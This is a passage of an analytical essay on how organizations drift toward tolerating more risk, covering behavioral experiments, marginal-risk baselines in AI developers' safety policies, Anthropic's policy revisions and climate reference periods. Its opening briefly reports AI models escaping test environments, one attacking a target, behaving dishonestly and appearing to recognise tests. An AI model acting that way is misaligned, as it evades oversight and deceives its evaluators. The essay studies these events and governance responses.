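Nobody was hurt, but the UK institute still treated the event as a near miss. Its researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling the model that its target was a real, unconnected person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models did attack less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop might not carry over to a situation they believed was real. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That wording also reflects a vulnerable interpretation, as do the calls for a slower pace that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI made or supported in September.

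On August 2, the European Commission's AI Office, which has an evaluation unit of 36 people, gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of advanced models. By October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

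Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organization. A company that has broken the rules could have to pay up to 3% of its annual sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

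Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026; Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Stanciuc's account mentions that regulators might get around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' objection is about jurisdiction, so someone could accept it and still think the incidents very dangerous. But if it succeeds, regulators will have less power to make companies explain the next escape from a test.

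The experiments suggest judging all these responses by what people do next, because Dillon and Tinsley's participants showed their reduced sense of danger in their choices. The UK test ran with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. A company or institute that had taken the vulnerable lesson would change such arrangements, or give a reason for keeping them other than the lack of a catastrophe so far. If the three cases count as three similar events, the calculation behind the rule of three allows a chance as high as 63% that the next one ends in catastrophe. The true chance may be much lower, but three escapes are too few to show that.

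Regulators also have to consider whether punishment will discourage disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their breaches themselves, but a company may keep quiet about an escape that no outsider noticed if it expects reporting one to bring an investigation. Aviation's bargain suggests that a regulator could protect companies that promptly report a model leaving its test environment without reaching anyone else, and keep the power to penalize them if the model breaks into another organization's systems.

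## Whether judging each small step from the present hides the total change

A company that loosens its precautions slightly after each harmless escape never has to decide whether to loosen them a lot. Its staff compare each change with the current arrangement, which already includes the earlier changes. After ten changes, the precautions may be looser than anyone would have approved in a single decision. This version of the drift argument combines several psychological effects that researchers have mostly studied separately, and not all of those effects support it.

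### The pull of the present arrangement

Status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Some students read that every option was new, while others read that one was already in place. In a question about dividing a budget, 18% chose a 70–30 split when all four options were new, but 52% chose it when it was the existing split. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three.

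The status quo also influences people who can choose any number. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to act as a water commissioner and divide scarce water between a town and its farmers. The students read the same facts about demand, but different figures for how much water the previous commissioner had given the town.

| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation the students chose |
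|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

A difference of 200,000 between the lowest and highest starting points moved the average decision by only 47,000, about a quarter as much. If these students' decisions influenced the next commissioner to the same extent, the difference would shrink to about 11,000. An old excess would therefore fade, as long as each commissioner also considered how much water people needed. For an excess to build up, decision-makers would have to rely almost entirely on the previous figure, which is more likely when they have little other evidence about the right level.

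The water decision is an example of anchoring, in which a number that people have just considered pulls their own estimate toward it. In the classic experiment, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the answer.

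The anchoring effect has replicated well. In 2014 the Many Labs project tested four anchoring questions in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people in total, and found a large effect for all four. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for adjustment in one direction. Whatever its cause, anchoring could affect safety limits, because last year's limit is an anchor for a reviewer who sees it before proposing a new one.

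### How fast reference points move

An anchor shifts an estimate toward itself, whereas a reference point determines whether people experience an outcome as a gain or a loss. If the reference point moves after every step, people may stop counting the earlier steps as losses.

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, measured how far people's reference points move by asking what share price today would feel as good or as bad as an earlier price change. Suppose a share has risen from $30 to $36. Someone whose reference point is still $30 would be just as pleased to see $36 again, but someone whose reference point has moved to $36 would need $42. Reference points moved further after gains than after losses. The published version, *Reference point adaptation* (2008), found the same asymmetry when participants had real money at stake.

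If people experience a more useful product as a gain and a growing risk as a loss, they should get used to the usefulness faster than to the risk. That would slow the drift, although a share price is much easier to see than a risk.

*Reference-Point Formation and Updating* reports another finding, which conflicts with the updating formula in the gas-network example, where old observations gradually lose their influence. People saw a series of share prices, and their reference was best described as a combination of the first price and the last, with less weight on those in between. If the network's manager simply averaged the first year and the current one, the gap between the current number of leaks and this reference would be 20 in 2020 and 40 in 2040, instead of leveling off at 10. The manager would always see half of the total change, however slowly it came. But a new manager hired in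 2020 would start from 140 leaks, so staff turnover could still hide the earlier rise.

People also differ in which reference point they use. *Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, compared three in an experiment and found that the status quo was the most common, ahead of the experimenter's expectation of what participants would earn and the average earnings of their peers. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) call the evidence on how reference points form scarce and mixed, so the drift argument cannot assume that they move quickly.

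### Why ten small losses should hurt more than one large one

Even if the reference does move after every step, there is a gap in the usual story. In prospect theory, people feel each loss relative to their reference point, and a loss twice as large feels less than twice as bad. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates give the value of losing x as

v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88

The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 means that a loss of 1 feels 2.25 times as strong as a gain of 1. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further unit of the same loss hurt a little less. If the reference point resets after every step, each small loss starts again at the steepest part of the value curve.

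| How a loss of 10 arrives | Value of each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 10 | −17.1 | −17.1 |
| Two steps of 5 | −9.3 | −18.5 |
| Ten steps of 1 | −2.25 | −22.5 |
| A hundred steps of 0.1 | −0.30 | −29.7 |

Splitting a loss into n equal steps multiplies the total pain by n^0.12. So if the reference point moves with each step, a gradual loss should be more painful overall than the same loss taken all at once.

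Judging each step separately could also make people refuse gradual change. Suppose each unit of risk brings a benefit worth 2. People would reject a single step, because the benefit of 2 is less than the perceived loss of 2.25, but they would accept all ten steps at once, because the total benefit of 20 is more than the perceived loss of 17.1. If the value of the benefit curves with the same exponent as the loss, splitting the change makes no difference, and people who would refuse the whole change would also refuse each step. In both cases, prospect theory alone gives no reason to expect people to accept a change in ten steps if they would refuse it all at once.

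To explain how small steps hide the total change, the drift argument must also assume that people accept each step on its own and never add the steps up. This could happen if each step is smaller than the just-noticeable difference, so that it feels like a loss of zero instead of 2.25. The reference point must then move before the next step, or the unnoticed losses will soon add up to one that people notice.

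A large total increase in risk could also build up when people notice every step but follow a rule that limits only one step at a time, as some rules for approving AI models by their added risk do. Suppose a rule allows any change that raises the risk by no more than 5% of its current level. Fifteen approvals can then double the risk, even if every reviewer measures it perfectly and dislikes each increase. This can happen without anyone getting used to the risk, and a limit on the total would prevent it.

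### Experiments on gradual and abrupt change

The best-known direct test of the argument is no longer reliable evidence. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars of pennies, much as an auditor approves a client's accounts. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but the researchers checked one round in ten and deducted $5 if an approved estimate was off by more than 10%.

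The jars always held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round, reaching $14 in the eleventh round. The rest saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and the average penalty was 50 cents, so someone who knew the estimate was false could still gain slightly by approving it. A second study therefore asked 74 people to make their own estimates after 12 rounds, and paid them for accuracy. The gradual group's average estimate was $11.14 and the abrupt group's was $10.23, both well below $14. Taken at face value, the difference between the groups would mean that gradual change had altered what people believed as well as what they would approve.

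In a 2025 Many Co-Authors statement on *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Bazerman wrote that a direct replication of one representative study had not confirmed the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The Atlantic reports that a Harvard investigation found research misconduct by Gino in four papers, not including this one. Gino denies any wrongdoing.

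*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and only 55% held up. A single positive study of gradual change is therefore not convincing evidence, especially since the other studies had conflicting results.

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* examined a similar question with professional auditors. The auditors evaluated executives' decisions about misreporting earnings, and it made no difference to them whether smaller indiscretions had led up to the misreporting.

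Other experiments tested whether people who commit small violations go on to commit larger ones. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), people solved problems for money and could cheat. Big Think quotes the researchers as saying that about 60% cheated in the final round, at $2.50 a problem, when they had been able to cheat for smaller sums earlier. Only about 30% did when the final round was their first opportunity. The researchers attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people justify a small violation and then use the same justification for a larger one.

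*The road to bribery and corruption* (Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) found in four experiments that people were less likely to offer a large bribe when they could work up to it through a smaller one. Participants played the chief executive of a construction company bidding for a public contract. According to Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, one group could first invite a public official to a banquet, which won them half of all tied bids, and later offer a trip to Paris, which won them every tie. The other group could offer only the trip. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds of offering the trip were 4.82 times higher in the trip-only group, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. For example, if 20% of the banquet-first group had offered the trip, about 55% of the trip-only group would have done so.

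The bribery result fits prospect theory, since a person who feels bad about each bribe may prefer to feel bad once. The cheating result fits the drift argument better. This may be because the bribery players faced two distinct acts that were hard to miss, whereas people who cheat on a series of similar problems can treat each instance as much like the last. But the experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation is a guess.

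None of these studies asked people to accept a danger. A closer test would show safety reviewers a system whose stated accident risk rises from 1% to 5%, either in ten steps or in one, and ask after each step whether they would keep it running. Some reviewers would also see the original 1% figure each time. If reviewers approved the gradual increase more often than the single one, but only when they weren't shown the original figure, that would support the assumption that people fail to add up the steps.

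### Resisting the next step and defending the last

Status quo bias should limit drift by making people resist each new risk, but once they have taken a step, that step becomes part of the status quo, and the same bias makes them reluctant to reverse it.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's pooled results suggest a rough formula for how people's choices depend on what is already in place. An option that would get a given share of votes if nothing were yet in place gets about 0.83 times that share when an alternative is in place, and 17 percentage points more than that when the option itself is in place. If 40% of a company's managers would let an AI agent work without review when choosing afresh, about 33% would vote to end reviews while the company still had them, but about 50% would vote to continue without reviews once they had ended. The formula is based on students' answers to hypothetical questions,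 so these figures only illustrate the pattern.

The bias can therefore keep an increase in risk in place, but it doesn't cause the increase. That has to come from something else, such as a competitor's release, an executive's order or a software update that switches on a new feature by default. If most such changes add risk, a group may vote to keep steps that it would have rejected beforehand. The bias would equally protect a precaution that a company adopted after an accident, even if the precaution later turned out to be useless.

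### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for status quo bias. People who think it would be bad to change some quantity in one direction should also consider changing it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than those on either side. Someone who opposes extending the human lifespan, for example, should say whether shortening it would be an improvement and, if not, why the current length happens to be right.

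The reasoning is that a quantity can take many values and few are likely to be the best available, so the present value would be the best only by coincidence. Bostrom and Ord's main example was technology to enhance human intelligence, but *The reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the test applies to any decision about changing a quantity.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $1,000 per purchase without human approval. The limit began at $100, and the company has raised it three times. Someone now proposes cutting it to $500, and the team objects that staff would have too many purchases to check. To apply the reversal test, the team considers whether it would like to raise the limit to $2,000. If not, it has to explain why $1,000 is better than either alternative. It might answer that nearly all routine purchases cost less than that, and that the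 company can easily absorb a mistake of that size. If it can say only that everyone is used to the limit, status quo bias is the likelier explanation for its preference.

But a team willing to raise the limit to $2,000 passes the test, and could pass again at $4,000, because the test detects attachment to the present level, not a habit of moving in one direction. To detect drift, the company should also ask whether the people who set the $100 limit would have agreed to $1,000 in one step and, if not, what it has learned since.

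One objection to the test is that the present level may suit people because they have organized their lives around it. The company may have hired just enough staff to check purchases above $1,000 and negotiated its insurance on that basis, so a change in either direction would be costly. Bostrom and Ord accept that the status quo is sometimes justified, and they write that people can often meet the test's challenge, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry *reversal test*.

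The objection is sound, but it applied equally to raising the limit from $100, because the company had organized itself around that limit too. If the company disregarded such disruption each time it raised the limit, it cannot consistently treat disruption as a decisive reason against lowering it. The company may still have a good reason to stay at $1,000, but it should compare the disruption of going back with all the extra risk it has taken on since the limit was $100, not just the risk added by the last increase.

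## How AI companies choose the baseline for added risk

AI companies face a similar choice whenever they release a model. They can measure its danger against the world before powerful AI or against the most dangerous model people can already use. Their published safety policies increasingly focus on the risk a new model adds relative to a chosen baseline (marginal risk) rather than the total risk (absolute risk).

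Judging a model by the risk it adds is often sensible. If a model only repeats instructions for making a poison that anyone can find with a search engine, withholding the model protects nobody. Added risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. Testers can more easily compare what people achieve with and without a model.

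How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list four that a company might use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A model released in 2026 could add a great deal of risk compared with the technology of 2023, but almost none compared with a competitor's model released a month earlier.

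### Small additions to a moving baseline

A 2025 workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divides baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. The paper's review of company policies found that developers did not consistently specify which type they used.

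Suppose a company may release any model that adds no more than e to the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack. Under a post-AI baseline, the first model adds e to the risk of 2023 and becomes the new baseline, and the second may then add another e. After n releases the total is

n·e

If a company allows 0.1 percentage points of added risk, a pre-AI baseline requires the risk after every release to stay within 0.1 points of its 2023 level. A post-AI baseline measures each model against a world that already includes earlier models, so 20 releases could add 2 points in total while reviewers truthfully report 0.1 points each time.

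The sum is based on the assumptions that each release uses its full allowance, that each becomes the baseline for the next, and that nothing offsets the increase. If half the releases add no risk, the total is half as large. If vaccines or software defenses improve fast enough, the total may not grow at all. But the rule limits added risk per release, not per year, so six companies that each released three models a year could add 1.8 points in that time. A company that wanted to add five times the allowance could spread it over five releases.

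The fixed baseline limits total risk only when the danger depends on the most dangerous model available, as it roughly does when an attacker can pick any model. Accident risk can add up across models because each model can cause its own accident. If each of ten models had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 9.6%, even though each model might meet a limit of 1% added risk relative to 2023. A reviewer who asked only whether the tenth model was more dangerous than the ninth would find no added risk.

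A fixed baseline can also block a release without making anyone safer. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may not prevent any attacks, yet a comparison with 2023 would count all of the new model's risk as added risk. A company therefore needs the post-AI baseline to judge what its release would change, and the pre-AI baseline to judge how far total risk has risen. The workshop paper recommends that developers state which baseline they are using, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

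A moving baseline doesn't have to loosen standards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but the principle allows no added risk, so new systems can't raise the total. If each new system is a little safer than the last, the standard becomes stricter.

### What the companies' clauses allow

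By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety policies for advanced AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the key wording in force that month.

| Company and date of policy | Wording | What a rival's model could change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | The safeguards for dangerous models |
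| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model may lack "capabilities meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | The recommended level of security |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | The safeguards for dangerous models |
| Meta, February 2025 | The threat "would not occur without this particular model" | Whether a model counts as critically dangerous |
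| Microsoft, February 2025 | Uplift "over and above currently available tools and information" | Whether a model counts as dangerous, and how much |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | Possibly, whether a model counts as dangerous |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have to decide to relax a safeguard. Meta, Microsoft and perhaps Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need the safeguard. A rival's release could then lower the requirements at these companies without anyone there proposing it.

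OpenAI set the most conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it was. If every company followed this rule, they could not keep weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to one another, but all of them could end up only slightly more protective than the least careful developer.

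Meta's test, read literally, could exempt every company. If two companies release models that each make the same attack possible, the attack would still be possible if only one of them had been released, so neither model meets the definition. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker has been exposed to asbestos in five mines and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

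Not all of the policies have moved toward looser comparisons. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the clause about security.

### The companies' reasons and the replies

Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that once a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, their own safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk. Safeguards also take money and time, so a company that keeps them may fall behind a rival without making the world noticeably safer. None of the policies mentions this competitive motive explicitly, but Williams and colleagues think it may matter. They add that strict safety can be an advantage, because it attracts customers and staff and prepares a company for later regulation.

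Their main reply is that a company can rarely know whether the argument applies. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add meaningful risk. Companies struggle to make such judgments even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Companies have less information about a rival's model, and outsiders cannot see some of its safeguards. A company under pressure to cut costs may also be too quick to conclude that its rival is careless.

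Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some risks. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch to it, or may get more from using two models together. In each case, relaxing the safeguards on a second model adds danger. The argument is weaker still for harm to ordinary users. Suppose a safeguard prevents a chatbot from giving medical advice that would seriously harm one user in a million. If a company with 50 million users removed that safeguard, its chatbot would seriously harm about 50 of them, whatever the company's rivals had done.

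Williams and colleagues also distinguish two ways standards could erode across the industry. One careless company could trigger a sudden drop as the others rush to match it, or many companies could each lower their standards by a small, defensible amount without anyone noticing the total. They compare the second to a frog in slowly heated water. They argue that these dangers are plausible, but report no case of a company invoking its clause.

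### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the company must apply more safeguards. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Rivals' models could affect this commitment only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted government authorities.

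The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* aimed to keep the absolute risk from the company's own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this aim with a focus on the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved protection of its models against theft by hostile states to the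 recommendations.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the absolute risk from its models. If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Readers can compare successive reports, although the policy sets no numerical limit on total risk.

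Barkett and colleagues suggested coding each revision of a company's policy as stricter or more permissive. Anthropic's online version history (2026) and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allow a rough attempt.

| Version | Looser or narrower | Stricter or more open |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader exception for rivals' models; full tests every six months, not three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
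| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause; some safeguards become recommendations | Risk Reports; board approval for marginal-risk arguments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | – | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
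| 3.2, April 2026 | – | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady AI progress does not trigger the research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a public report |

Counting entries would be misleading, since dropping the commitment to pause matters far more than lengthening a testing interval. Version 3.3, from May 2026, is hard to code because it made the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it has to be able to replace scarce experts, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough.

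The change log also records how each version differs from the one before, so someone who reads only the latest entry sees a small step. The change since the first version, in 2023, is larger. In that version, a rival's weak safeguards were a reason for Anthropic to relax its own only in an emergency. By version 3.4, rivals' conduct helped determine which safeguards Anthropic would commit to.

The policy has tied one baseline to a date and removed the date from another. In version 3.4, a footnote to the threshold for new weapons compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This is a pre-AI baseline in the workshop paper's sense, and later models can't shift it. In February, a model met the threshold for automated AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, Anthropic instead required progress to be twice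 as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the best sustained rate it had observed without such help. The expected rate is a matter of judgment, so it could change.

### Learning, competitive pressure or drift

Anthropic may have loosened its policy because it learned that the old rules were wrong, because competition made them a disadvantage, or because it gradually came to tolerate more risk. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

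| Evidence | Learning | Competitive pressure | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes before a looser rule | A finding that a danger is smaller or a safeguard ineffective | A rival's release or weaker policy | No new reason, perhaps only a limit that is about to apply |
| What happens if rivals tighten their rules | Little, unless they have found something new | The old rule returns | The looser rule stays |
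| How staff explain the change | They can say what the old rule got wrong | They would restore the old rule if others followed | The old rule now just seems excessive |

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also said that government action had been slow and that a report by the research organization RAND had called the highest security standard "currently not possible". These points suggest that the old promises were hard to keep, but they are not evidence that the models were safer than Anthropic had thought.

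Anthropic gives competition as a reason, arguing that a company that paused alone would lose the ability to do safety research and influence the industry. But it wrote in version 3.0 that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it changed the rule in anticipation. Williams and Freund largely accept the reasoning, and prefer an honest statement of constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They still worry that dropping the commitment makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

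With version 3.0, Anthropic made one large change openly and explained it at length, which does not look much like the gradual drift described at NASA. The timing of some changes is more troubling. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed the policy's lower threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. In May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its stricter security standard eight days before first applying it. A company learns most about a rule when it is close to applying it, but that is also when the rule starts to cost money, so the timing alone can't distinguish between the three explanations.

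Version 3.0 counts as drift in tolerated risk only if Anthropic's argument fails to justify it. That argument holds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces total risk by more than it adds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies copy good safety practices, partly because job candidates tell those companies why they chose Anthropic. But Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and a company that profits from competing at the frontier has an incentive to believe that its influence on safety practices is the larger one.

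Events in November 2026 complicate all three explanations. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing to US regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, and judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

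That declaration supports one of the arguments for rewriting the policy. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that it had reached a threshold, because the admission could force it to pause. Once the consequences were milder, Anthropic declared a threshold met before any released model had clearly met it. However, a threshold with milder consequences also provides less protection.

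On November 30, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei calls the company's actions voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic was therefore willing to be more cautious than its written promises required, which drift or competition alone would not predict.

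However, the delay may not have hurt Anthropic much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, and also describes mounting criticism of the company by AI safety advocates. A delay that lost Anthropic customers while a rival pressed ahead would be a stronger test. The restart in January could also be informative if Anthropic states beforehand which security improvements it must finish and outside evaluators confirm that it has finished them. Resuming without them because a competitor has released a stronger model would point to competitive pressure.

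## Whether fixed reference periods make slow change visible

Anthropic tied one of its baselines to the AI models of 2023 and left another open to revision. Climate scientists have used fixed and moving baselines side by side for decades, so their records show how each affects the visibility of a slow trend.

### The 30-year normal and the periods that stay fixed

When a weather forecaster calls a day "five degrees above normal", "normal" usually means a 30-year average for that place and time of year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes such averages as both a benchmark for judging recent conditions and a guide to what conditions people can expect in a given place. One average can serve both purposes in a stable climate, but in a warming climate the benchmark for long-term change should stay the same, while a guide to next winter should be based on recent years.

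Before 2015, the standard climate normals covered separate 30-year blocks, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) then redefined them as the latest 30 years ending in a year that ends in 0, so countries now update them every ten years, and the current period is 1991–2020. In a 2021 circular, WMO explained the change by noting that someone who used the 1961–1990 average in 2022 to plan for energy demand in 2023–2025 would probably reach the wrong conclusion. But WMO kept 1961–1990 as a fixed period for assessing long-term change.

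Two other fixed periods are in common use. The goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C is relative to 1850–1900, which stands in for the climate before large-scale industry, according to Stockholm University's *SMHI revised definition of the climatological normal*. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, uses the 1901–2000 average in its monthly climate reports. NOAA's *Decadal update from NCEI gives forecasters and public latest averages for 1991–2020* says the agency uses this period because it doesn't change every decade and is easy to explain to people without technical training.

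| Reference period | Does it move? | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 30 years, now 1991–2020 | Every ten years | Planning and daily weather reports |
| 1961–1990 | No | Comparing long-term change between countries and studies |
| 1901–2000 | No | NOAA's monthly climate reports |
| 1850–1900 | No | Temperature goals |

How unusual a month looks depends on the reference period. Headwaters Wire's *October 2026 was warmest October globally, Copernicus says* (2026) reports figures from the European Union's climate service showing that October 2026 was 0.05 °C warmer than the previous record October, 0.90 °C above the 1991–2020 average and 1.75 °C above the 1850–1900 average. NOAA's *Monitoring Global Temperature and Precipitation in October 2026* (2026) puts the month 1.43 °C above the twentieth-century average. By coincidence, WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) also gives about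 1.43 °C for the whole of 2025, but relative to 1850–1900. A reader who saw these two figures without their baselines might think that October 2026 was no more unusual than 2025, although it was about 0.3 °C further above the 1850–1900 average.

### What happens when the normals are replaced

Suppose a place warms by exactly 0.02 °C a year. The average for 1991–2020 then equals the temperature at the middle of that period, so the anomaly in year y is

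0.02 × (y − 2005.5)

This gives an anomaly of 0.31 °C in 2021 and 0.49 °C in 2030. In 2031 the 2001–2030 normals take effect, the midpoint moves forward ten years, and the anomaly falls back to 0.31 °C, although 2031 is warmer than 2030.

| Year | Normals in use | Anomaly from the normals in use | Anomaly from 1961–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1991–2020 | 0.31 °C | 0.91 °C |
| 2030 | 1991–2020 | 0.49 °C | 1.09 °C |
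| 2031 | 2001–2030 | 0.31 °C | 1.11 °C |
| 2040 | 2001–2030 | 0.49 °C | 1.29 °C |
| 2050 | 2011–2040 | 0.49 °C | 1.49 °C |

Someone who sees only the third column learns that every year is somewhat warm, but not that the place keeps getting warmer. Under the pre-2015 rule, the anomaly would have climbed to 0.89 °C over 30 years and then fallen back to 0.31 °C. The new rule makes the resets smaller and more frequent.

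Copernicus, the European climate service, switched to the 1991–2020 normals in January 2021. That month was 0.43 °C above the old average and 0.24 °C above the new one, according to TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data*. The switch lowered the reported anomaly by 0.19 °C, close to the 0.20 °C expected from the example.

Updating the reference period can make a warm year look cool. CCCA, Austria's network for climate research, reports that the country was 1.3 °C warmer in 1991–2020 than in 1961–1990. A year 1 °C warmer than the older average would therefore be 0.3 °C cooler than the newer one. When NOAA updated its normals in 2021, it warned that places that had warmed a lot would record "below normal" days more often, without having become colder.

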